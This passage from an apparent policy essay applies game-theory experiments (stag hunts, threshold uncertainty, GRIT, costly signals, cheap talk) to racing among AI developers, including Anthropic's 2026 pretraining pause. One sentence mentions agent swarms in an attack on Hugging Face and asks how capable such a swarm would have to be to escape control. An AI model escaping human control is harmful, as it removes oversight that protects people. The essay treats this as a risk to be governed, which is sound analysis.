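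The game is a stag hunt at both 60 and 90 per cent. At 60 per cent, a player should choose Safe only if the chance that the rival will do so is above 68 per cent. At 90 per cent, that threshold falls to 3 per cent, because choosing Unsafe has a very low expected payoff whatever the rival does. If participants had cared only about money and stuck to one option, they should have behaved very differently in the two cases.

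Players could, however, switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. That move carries a ninth of the maximum risk, so even when the maximum is 90 per cent, the player faces a 10 per cent risk and can expect about 99 points. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analyse, the only equilibrium at 90 per cent is to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

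That strategy does well partly because, under the game's rules, a player who doesn't win the race doesn't risk a setback. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who starts Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and never wins. At 90 per cent, this is worth 16.6 points in a nine-round race, compared with 6.8 for playing Unsafe throughout. Outside the game, coming second would not protect an AI company from a catastrophe caused by the company in front.

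### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected participants to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and expected people's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to influence how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their taste for gambling did not predict their choices.

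The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing that behaviour didn't match their original model. Participants in that version chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, and the difference from the other two versions is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the three groups played on different dates and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent of those in the 60 per cent version. The difference is no longer significant in a regression that controls for nationality, sex and age, and allows for the two members of a pair influencing each other.

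The rest of the study is exploratory. The researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed, so what they found is more likely to be an accident of one dataset. The clearest pattern is that participants tended to follow their rival. When a player was level and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Some of this may come from differences between pairs, since in some pairs both people are inclined to play Unsafe. The preregistered type of regression allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. With that regression, the figure falls to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

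The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. But among players who had just played Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players get ahead by playing Unsafe.

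The odds of playing Unsafe later were also about a third higher for participants who opened with an Unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all three patterns as associations and do not claim that one move caused the next. Their evolutionary model doesn't show whether it did. When players strongly favour successful strategies, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play at 90 per cent, whereas participants played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The researchers get closer to the data by making imitation weak and random changes of strategy common, but a model with that much noise does little to explain why people chose Unsafe.

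The failed prediction about risk levels may matter most for AI policy. A fine or liability rule that raises the cost of carelessness to a developer from high to very high might deter less carelessness than the payoffs imply, at least if one careless step is enough to win. Influencing how rivals behave looks more promising, though the evidence for this needs to be confirmed in a preregistered test.

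### Disasters that hit everyone

A setback in this race harms only the player who took the risk. AI developers worry more about disasters that harm everyone, and experiments on climate change include that risk. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game in which six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they haven't paid in. Otherwise they lose it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, which they know in advance.

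A fair share of the target is €20, which leaves a player with €20. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10 per cent, €20 when it is 50 and €4 when it is 90, so paying is worthwhile for the group only at 90 per cent. Half of the ten groups reached the target at 90 per cent, one did at 50 and none did at 10. The failures at low risk are what one would expect from self-interested players, but at 90 per cent everyone in the groups that failed would have been much better off if their group had reached the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a later experiment with the 90 per cent version as its baseline, also stresses how often groups failed even at that risk.

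The players in that game know exactly how much they need to pay, but nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before it is too dangerous. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how this kind of ignorance affects cooperation among 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15.

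In one version the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the others they knew only a range, such as 145 to 155 or 100 to 200, within which every value was equally likely. The average was always 150, and it was always best for the group as a whole to buy enough chips to reach the top of the range.

The width of the range determined whether a student gained by buying the last expensive chip. The chip cost €1 and returned €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the range was 10 chips wide, the chip lowered the probability of disaster by a tenth, which was worth €1.50 to the buyer. If it was 20 chips wide, the reduction was worth only €0.75. The gain equals the net cost when the width is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Students were in a game like the stag hunt below that width and in a prisoner's dilemma above it.

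| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster (out of 10) | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the calculation predicted it would. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not certain to avoid disaster still had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so. With a range of 100 to 200, only one group had any chance, and it was 7 per cent. Honesty fell along with cooperation, although the students' pledges were non-binding in every version. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite their 2012 experiment, in which cooperation was unaffected by uncertainty about how much a disaster would cost but destroyed by uncertainty about where the threshold lay.

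These students made a single decision, whereas AI developers can learn as they go. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round game much like Milinski's. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90 per cent paid in at least $120, compared with 30 per cent of those that never learned more than the wide range. The figure was 40 per cent after a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156, and 70 per cent after one that narrowed it to $108–132.

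With only ten groups per version, the difference between 70 and 30 per cent could be due to chance. But the narrow warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. Only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, though this was just $22 a person.

These results are also somewhat encouraging. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the group in the uncertain version would have paid about $11 if the players had cared only about their own money, but it paid $101 on average. People faced with an unknown threshold restrain themselves far more than a selfish player would, though often not enough.

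### An AI agreement with an unknown danger line

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know where safe development ends. Suppose instead that a company knows only that development is safe up to a certain point. Each month of progress beyond that point would earn it $2 billion, but a disaster would cost it $50 billion. If the point that triggers a disaster is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 10 months of progress, the first month adds 10 percentage points of risk. The company would lose $5 billion on average to gain $2 billion, so it stops at the last point known to be safe.

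Suppose the line lies somewhere in the next 50 months and crossing it would cause a disaster at once. The first month adds 2 percentage points of risk, at an expected cost to the company of $1 billion. That is less than the company gains, so it continues. After 25 months without a disaster, the line must lie in the remaining 25. Another month would then cost the company as much as it gains, so it would stop, having already run a 50 per cent risk. Five such companies deciding together would consider their combined loss of $250 billion and stop at the beginning. The wide range of possible positions for the line turns their problem from one of assurance into a prisoner's dilemma, as it did for Barrett and Dannenberg's students.

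AI developers may be worse off than the students in one respect. A generous student could make up for a stingy one by buying more chips. But the danger from AI may depend on the most advanced system, and if so, extra restraint by four companies would not offset a fifth company building a dangerous system.

So a vague warning may do little to support an agreement. The attack on Hugging Face showed developers that swarms of agents could cause serious harm, but not how much more capable a swarm would have to be to escape control. Research that slightly narrows the uncertainty about where that danger line lies might not help either. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cutting the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, while cutting it from 20 to 10 saved four.

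Developers are also likely to place the danger line too high. *On the Provision of Public Goods (2015)* describes earlier experiments in which people who were less certain about the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it and take too much. One explanation is optimism, and another is that people confuse a wide range of possible sizes with a high average. Developers who are unsure how far they can safely go might make the same mistake. Self-interest can also distort their estimates. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* argues that governments dispute climate science in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change partly to strengthen their position in negotiations. A company close to a proposed capability limit would have a similar reason to argue that the evidence supports a higher one.

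Real developers do not even know the odds. In most of these experiments, participants knew the range and that every value in it was equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that when researchers hid the probabilities, groups did worse in some studies and about the same in others. The experiments with known odds may therefore make the prospects for AI look slightly better than they are.

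Developers could avoid some of these difficulties by agreeing on an artificial limit. If crossing a precisely defined level of capability brought a certain and large penalty, nobody would need to know exactly where a disaster begins. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion for the climate and point to the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to help protect the ozone layer. But companies would also need to know precisely where the limit lies in practice. If two laboratories calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist says they do, a limit based on it would bring back the uncertainty it was supposed to remove.

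Intermediate targets may help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which requiring groups to reach a smaller target by the middle of the game modestly raised their chances of reaching the final one. An AI agreement could similarly start with limits for the next few months, which developers know more about, and postpone decisions about later limits.

### People who cooperate if others do

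Evidence that people tend to follow a rival's last move extends well beyond one AI experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han note that copying the other player's last move is among the most common strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. The best-known measurement of conditional cooperation is in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr. They put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token a student put into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the student lost 0.6 tokens while the group received 1.6 in total.

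People may give flattering answers when asked whether they would cooperate if others did, so the researchers had each student fill in a table saying how much they would pay for every possible average payment by the others. Some of these answers determined real earnings. About half paid more if the others paid more. About 30 per cent paid nothing, regardless of what the others paid. Most of the rest increased their payments up to a point and then reduced them.

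These results give some credibility to a developer that says it would slow down if its rivals did, because many people mean such statements even when they would gain by cheating. They also show how easily conditional cooperation decays, since most conditional cooperators contributed slightly less than they expected from the others. If two companies each matched 90 per cent of the restraint they last saw in the other, their restraint would fall to about half its original level after six rounds, even though neither intended to cheat.

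Cooperation is also less likely when more companies are involved. If each company had a 30 per cent chance of being a free rider, as the students did, two companies would both be willing to cooperate about half the time, but five would all be willing only 17 per cent of the time. If conditional cooperators can respond to a free rider only by giving up their own restraint, they punish everyone else too. Irwin's *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* recommends giving them a way to punish only the defectors, along with better and faster public information about who is cooperating.

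Persuasion seems to work mainly on people who are already willing to cooperate. In a climate game reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, letting players communicate their mood and expectations improved results by helping cooperative players to keep paying when the group had fallen behind its target, but it had no effect on committed free riders. For AI, this suggests that reassuring a worried but willing developer is more worthwhile than appealing to the conscience of one that intends to race.

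### Would companies behave like the participants?

Companies are groups, and groups may not behave as individuals do. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups and found that groups generally compete more with each other than individuals do. Psychologists call this the discontinuity effect. They attribute it to fear, because people expect a group to exploit them, and to greed, because members can encourage each other to put the group's gain first.

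The effect was larger when members had to reach a joint decision and when the conflict of interest was severe. Both conditions apply to a board deciding whether to delay a valuable product, so experiments on individuals may overstate how much restraint companies would show. But the effect was smaller when the opponent reliably answered cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition. A developer that does the same might reduce its rivals' fear.

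Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* (2010), found that teams of three coordinated much better than individuals in games where everyone gains by making the same choice. Being organisations may therefore help AI developers if they are in a stag hunt, though it probably makes things worse if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Delegation adds another complication, since a chief executive negotiates for shareholders and staff who may not welcome concessions. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015), 18 players formed six "countries" of three. The strategies that prevailed were extortionate, with players pushing others to bear more than their share of the cost. A company's leader could do the same while still preferring an agreement to a disaster.

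*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared political elites with ordinary citizens across 162 pairs of experimental treatments and found that scholars had exaggerated how differently the two groups respond. This is good evidence against dismissing an experiment just because its participants were students or online volunteers, who are commonly thought to be poor substitutes for experienced leaders. However, Kertzer studied political elites, not technology executives.

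Where leaders do differ from other people, they aren't always more calculating. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, in *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), had 102 experienced people from policy and business play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The experienced players rejected low offers more often than students and the general public. An AI executive might similarly turn down a slowdown that would benefit the company because it would benefit a rival much more.

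Experience can also make people less responsive to new information. At the Paris climate summit in 2015, researchers showed negotiators climate models' temperature projections and asked them to estimate future warming. *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts* reports that the negotiators gave these projections less weight than their own earlier beliefs. Business students who did the same task moved closer to the projections. Better measurements of AI risk may therefore do less for an agreement between confident executives than the threshold experiments suggest, because those experiments assume that everyone accepts the announced range.

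The stakes in these games are tiny. In the race experiment, 100 points were worth £2. Someone who always played Unsafe against a Safe rival gave up an average of 21 pence at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, and 94 pence at 90 per cent. Participants may have been willing to give up this much to win, or to find out what would happen, which could explain why the higher risk had no effect. Executives with billions of dollars at stake would presumably calculate more carefully.

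But careful calculation wouldn't necessarily make companies safer. Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by a billion doesn't remove the incentive to defect. Barrett and Dannenberg's students played for only a few euros, yet they responded to the difference between a threshold range of 10 chips and one of 20 much as the theory predicted. Large stakes could also weaken the goodwill that led groups in uncertain threshold games to contribute far more than self-interest required.

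The small number of real developers limits any forecast. Even with identical rules and payoffs, four groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's 145–155 version ensured safety and six did not. There is only one AI industry, and it could turn out like either kind of group. Its members also know each other by name, have long histories and can hire each other's staff, whereas most experiments use anonymous strangers. These relationships could help cooperation through reputation or hinder it through old grudges. A single free rider has little effect on the average of a large experiment, but could decide the outcome alone as the head of one of five leading companies.

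## Trust and misperception between rivals

Many people in the experiments cooperated only as long as others did, so whether a developer races can depend on its guess about what its rivals will do. In the illustrative stag hunt, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. A rumour that lowers a developer's estimate of that likelihood from 70 to 60 per cent is enough to make it race, even if both companies' aims and technology stay the same.

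A developer estimating whether a rival will hold back has to consider what the rival believes as well as what it wants. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B prefers joint restraint and a 20 per cent chance that B will race whatever happens. Even if B prefers restraint, it will hold back only if it trusts A. For the overall chance that B holds back to reach two thirds, A must be at least 83 per cent sure that a willing B trusts it, and B has to make the same calculation about A. Two companies that both want restraint can therefore end up racing because each doubts that the other trusts it. If restraint pays only when all four of a developer's rivals hold back, and they decide independently, the developer has to be about 90 per cent sure of each one to reach the same two-thirds chance.

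Lower exposure reduces the trust a developer needs: if holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one half.

### The security dilemma

International relations scholars have studied this problem mostly in arms races. A state that fears attack buys weapons, its neighbour cannot tell that they are for defence and buys its own, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. In this situation, called the security dilemma, what one side does to protect itself makes the other less safe. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

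AI developers have particular trouble with the second condition. Computing power bought for safety research can also train a stronger model. Better security around a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, keeps thieves out but also lets a company race without rivals copying its work. The plan that Amodei published in September 2026 is similarly ambiguous between states, because it calls for both safety talks with China and continued American export controls. He presents both as protection, but *Global Times* saw an attempt to hold China back.

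Biases make the dilemma worse. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described how leaders see a rival's conduct as more planned and coordinated than it is, while assuming that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. If the rival reacts with alarm, they conclude that it is hostile. The psychologist Scott Plous called one result a "perceptual dilemma": both sides most want mutual disarmament, but each thinks the other most wants to be the only one armed. *The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?* (1993) discusses his survey of American senators, which found this pattern. In the terms used here, the senators had the preferences of a stag hunt but thought their opponent had those of a prisoner's dilemma.

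People also overestimate how far ahead a rival is. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence analysts forecast that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about Soviet missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, the analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and it turned out that the United States was ahead.

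The Kennedy administration still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The mistaken estimate was one cause, along with Air Force lobbying and domestic politics. But Robert McNamara, defence secretary throughout, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union, which had been behind all along, then built up its own forces.

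Observers of AI companies can also err in the other direction. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis declared Google's Gemini models finished and said it no longer counted Google DeepMind as a leading laboratory. By November Gemini was back at the top of AI rankings, according to the journalist Stephen Morris, whose interview with DeepMind's new head appeared in Arabic as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*.

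### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is risky even if no race is under way. Such talk makes speed seem like the main goal and caution a way to lose. It also makes foreign researchers seem like opponents, which discourages the contact through which each side could learn what the other is doing. If it sets off a race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety and governments have more grounds for conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers and governments present AI as a shared project with shared benefits.

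Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), when many American politicians and executives were speaking of a race with China to superintelligence. He argued there was little evidence that the Chinese state was in such a race, as opposed to competing in AI products and their use across the economy. He also argued that the idea of a race was useful to people who wanted less regulation or more public money, and that it could come true if Beijing responded to American efforts to win.

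One objection is that talk of a race only describes competition that already exists. Companies do compete for customers, staff and computing power, and Amodei himself maintains that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If China's laboratories are close behind, softer language in Washington won't slow them down and might leave the public less prepared.

The effect of talking about a race depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk changes nothing, because the developers would race anyway. In a stag hunt, it can push a developer's estimate of the probability of a rival's restraint below two thirds. Talk can also help cause a real race, as it helped cause the American missile programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguishes commercial rivalry from a government's attempt to reach superintelligence first. Evidence of the former does not establish the latter,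 and someone who treats them as the same will expect less restraint than the evidence supports.

In a small example from Google, Morris reports that Gemini researchers put up the SemiAnalysis report at their desks as motivation. The competition already existed, but being told they had lost it seems to have made them more eager to win.

### Reassurance in small steps

If a race results from mistrust, one side may be able to end it by acting first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side says that it wants to reduce tension. It then announces a specific concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other side has promised anything, and invites a response without demanding a particular one. The concession has to be easy to check and too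 small to leave the first side defenceless. If the rival reciprocates, the first side makes a larger concession next. If the rival takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to restore the balance, then tries again.

Laboratory tests mostly support Osgood's method. In a typical experiment, a volunteer plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that announces it will cooperate and then does. Svenn Lindskold reviewed this research in 1978 and found support for most parts of the method. In experiments published the same year, he and Michael Collins found that GRIT drew more cooperation from both groups and individuals than copying the other player's last move did. Volunteers in these games can see at once whether the partner has kept its word, but rivals in a technology race usually can't.

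The best-known case outside the laboratory is the thaw of 1963. On 10 June President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming Western broadcasts. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni presented these events as a real-world test of the theory.

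It isn't clear that Kennedy's gesture caused the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, both had recently finished large series of atmospheric tests, and the Soviet leadership had fallen out with China. The two governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the speech announced a new round of talks they had already arranged. After the treaty, both kept testing underground and building missiles. The gesture may have helped two governments that were ready to agree, and in a stag hunt one can't expect a gesture to do more than that.

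### When a costly signal reassures

Small steps do little to show that a party is trustworthy, because one that plans to cheat can take them too. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) modelled how large a sacrifice a gesture must involve to be convincing. The sacrifice must be small enough that a trustworthy party will make it despite fearing exploitation, but too large for an untrustworthy party to make just to appear trustworthy.

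The stag hunt payoffs give a simple version of his argument. A willing developer gets 4 from joint restraint, 3 from racing alone, 2 from joint racing and 0 from restraining alone. For a determined racer the first two payoffs are swapped, so it always prefers to race. Each developer thinks there is an even chance that the other is willing, but a willing developer needs that chance to be above two thirds before restraint is the better choice. If they choose only once, both therefore race and get 2, even if both are willing.

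Now suppose they play in two stages, with part of the stakes decided in the first. If willing developers hold back in the first stage and racers don't, each learns the other's type before the second. The table shows what each type can expect if its rival takes first-stage restraint as proof of good faith.

| Share of stakes in first stage | Willing: holds back first | Willing: races at once | Racer: pretends first | Racer: races at once |
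|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.90 | 2.05 | 2.85 | 2.10 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.20 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 2.80 |

Restraint in the first stage works as a signal only if that stage carries between 40 and 67 per cent of the stakes. If it carries 10 per cent, a developer that intends to race gains by pretending to cooperate, so its rival can't learn anything from its restraint. If it carries 80 per cent, even a developer willing to cooperate is too afraid to go first. Osgood's first steps may therefore be too small to change anyone's mind, although a series of growing steps could eventually reach a size that a racer would refuse.

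Kydd thinks this explains how Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded the West that the Soviet Union had changed. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests, but American officials dismissed the gesture, saying the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. In 1988 he announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which a government planning to attack would not have wanted to do.

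### Anthropic's delay as a signal

These ideas can be applied to Anthropic's recent six-week postponement of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead, or between 12 and 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. Amodei said that no incident caused the delay, which makes it better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a forced stop would be. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

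*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related projects. This reduces its capacity to race. It may be a stronger signal than the delay, because a postponed training run can start at full speed in January, but rebuilding research teams takes time.

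Other facts make the sacrifice look smaller. Smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledges in a note cited by UA.News. Sales have not stopped either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic released two models on 9 November and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. But an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic also benefits directly from protecting its weights against theft, and a company determined to win might pause for that reason alone.

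Outsiders could observe very little of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time to refine them anyway. American officials said much the same about Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium. Another commenter replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

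The best evidence that the delay is real may be Anthropic's share prospectus. Tech Trenches reports that in the prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it recently postponed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The evaluators who now work inside the company might be able to confirm more.

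When a company announces a delay, how far a rival should revise its opinion of that company depends on how likely a company determined to race would be to announce the same thing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic is willing to hold back, and that a willing company would announce a delay nine times out of ten. If a racer would do so six times out of ten, the announcement raises the rival's estimate to 69 per cent, just enough for the rival to stop racing. If a racer would do so eight times out of ten, the estimate rises only to 63 per cent and the rival keeps racing. Anything that makes the delay harder to fake is therefore more useful than extending it by a few weeks that nobody can check.

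Anthropic followed Osgood's method only in part. It acted without waiting for others, but it told the public about the delay only after deciding on it, and it asked mainly for legislation rather than matching steps from particular rivals. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants a much larger gesture. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, Lifland would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In Kydd's terms, Lifland thinks the present signal is too small to prove anything to Beijing, while Amodei fears the consequences of going first if China keeps racing.

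OpenAI responded within hours, but accounts of its statement mention no new delay to match Anthropic's. It did promise to publish its models' progress on perplexity, which is commercially sensitive. This is the kind of concession Osgood had in mind, although it was not a response to Anthropic. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had presented the idea on 22 November. It also reports that outsiders cannot check the figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. Each company has offered a small sacrifice that the other has to take largely on trust.

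Google DeepMind's position looks less encouraging. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He credited recent gains partly to AI systems that help improve their successors, the process Amodei wants to slow, though he said Google would keep humans in charge of it. According to Morris, he also said the company's constant aim was to reach artificial general intelligence first.

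unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) dates the interview to 29 November, the day before Amodei's essay, so Kavukcuoglu's remarks were not a reply to Anthropic. He was presumably also addressing investors, whose concern about AI spending had cut the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, by half a trillion dollars in one day the month before. An executive who would gladly slow down if others did might tell investors the same thing. But rivals also read the interview, and it gives them no reason to expect restraint.

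They may also have been relying on the wrong person. Demis Hassabis, whom Alberto counted among the supporters of pacing, handed control of DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu in August and became its chairman. Kavukcuoglu told Morris that he still works closely with Hassabis, but that Hassabis's priorities have moved away from research on frontier language models.

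## Promises, public pledges and voluntary moratoria

The easiest way to address doubt about a rival's plans is to talk. Game theorists call a promise "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody enforces it. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, such promises change players' behaviour a great deal, although in theory they should have no effect.

David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. Talking before a one-off game raised cooperation by more than 45 percentage points, and talking before each round of a repeated game raised it by about 40. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) found an average effect of about one standard deviation. Assuming a normal distribution, a typical participant who could talk cooperated more than roughly 84 per cent of those who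 couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations when people met face to face but only 0.46 when they exchanged written messages. It was also stronger in larger groups, which is mildly encouraging for an industry with several leading companies.

Psychologists disagree about why discussion increases cooperation. It may make people feel that they belong to one group, or it may lead them to make promises that they feel bound to keep. *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation* (Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes, 1988) found some support for both ideas. Discussion mainly helped when the benefits went to the people who had talked, and promises were associated with higher cooperation only in groups where every member had promised.

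Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) shows that the obligation to keep a promise feels personal. After participants had exchanged messages, he gave some of them a new partner, who had often received a promise from someone else and didn't know about the switch. Participants kept their own promises much more often than they honoured a stranger's, although the partner stood to be just as disappointed. Similarly, if Hassabis's support for pacing was a promise, a successor at Google DeepMind may not feel bound by it.

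The effect weakens under conditions similar to those AI developers face. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had groups share a resource that they could overuse. Agreements lasted better when members could talk before every round than when they talked only once, and broke down more easily when each member could take more. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, far fewer students kept their pledges when uncertainty about the threshold made breaking them profitable. AI executives mostly address each other through essays, interviews and social media posts, which are closer to the written messages in Balliet's review than to the face-to-face meetings.

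The wording of a promise can also indicate whether the speaker will keep it. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talked and then secretly chose to split a jackpot or steal it. If one stole, that person took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. About half chose to split, although the jackpots averaged more than $20,000. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) found that contestants who made vague or conditional statements were less likely to split than those who promised plainly. Someone who has only said "I'd like us to share this" can steal without having strictly lied. An AI executive who says "We would slow down if the others did" has similar room to back out.

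### Public statements and common knowledge

A public assurance from one chief executive to another can remove doubts that a private one leaves. Suppose Altman and Amodei each tell a government adviser that they would accept a two-month delay, and the adviser tells each what the other said. Each now knows that the other is willing, but Altman may not know that Amodei has heard about Altman's willingness, and might therefore expect Amodei to race as a precaution. If they make the same statements on one stage, they have common knowledge: both know, both know that the other knows, and so on indefinitely. Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies, public meetings and advertisements during the most popular broadcasts are valuable partly because they create common knowledge. Someone who sees a product advertised during the Super Bowl knows that millions of others have just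 seen it too, which is useful if the product is worth having only when others have it.

In the earlier stag hunt calculation, A thought there was an 80 per cent chance that B preferred joint restraint, but to hold back, A also had to be 83 per cent sure that a willing B trusted it. A public declaration by both can remove that second doubt. If each expects a willing rival to treat the declaration as the signal to hold back, the chance that B holds back is 80 per cent, above the two thirds that A needs.

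This works even if the declaration reveals nothing about B's real intentions, and it probably wouldn't reveal much. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in games like this one a player who plans to defect also gains if the other cooperates. In the illustrative payoffs, a developer that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, so it would make the same declaration as a sincere developer. Gary Charness tested this point in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) and found that messages still greatly improved coordination when players sent them before choosing what to do. But if A initially thought there was only a 60 per cent chance that B was willing to hold back, a declaration that willing and unwilling companies would both sign could not raise that estimate to two thirds.

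### Pledges that depend on other pledges

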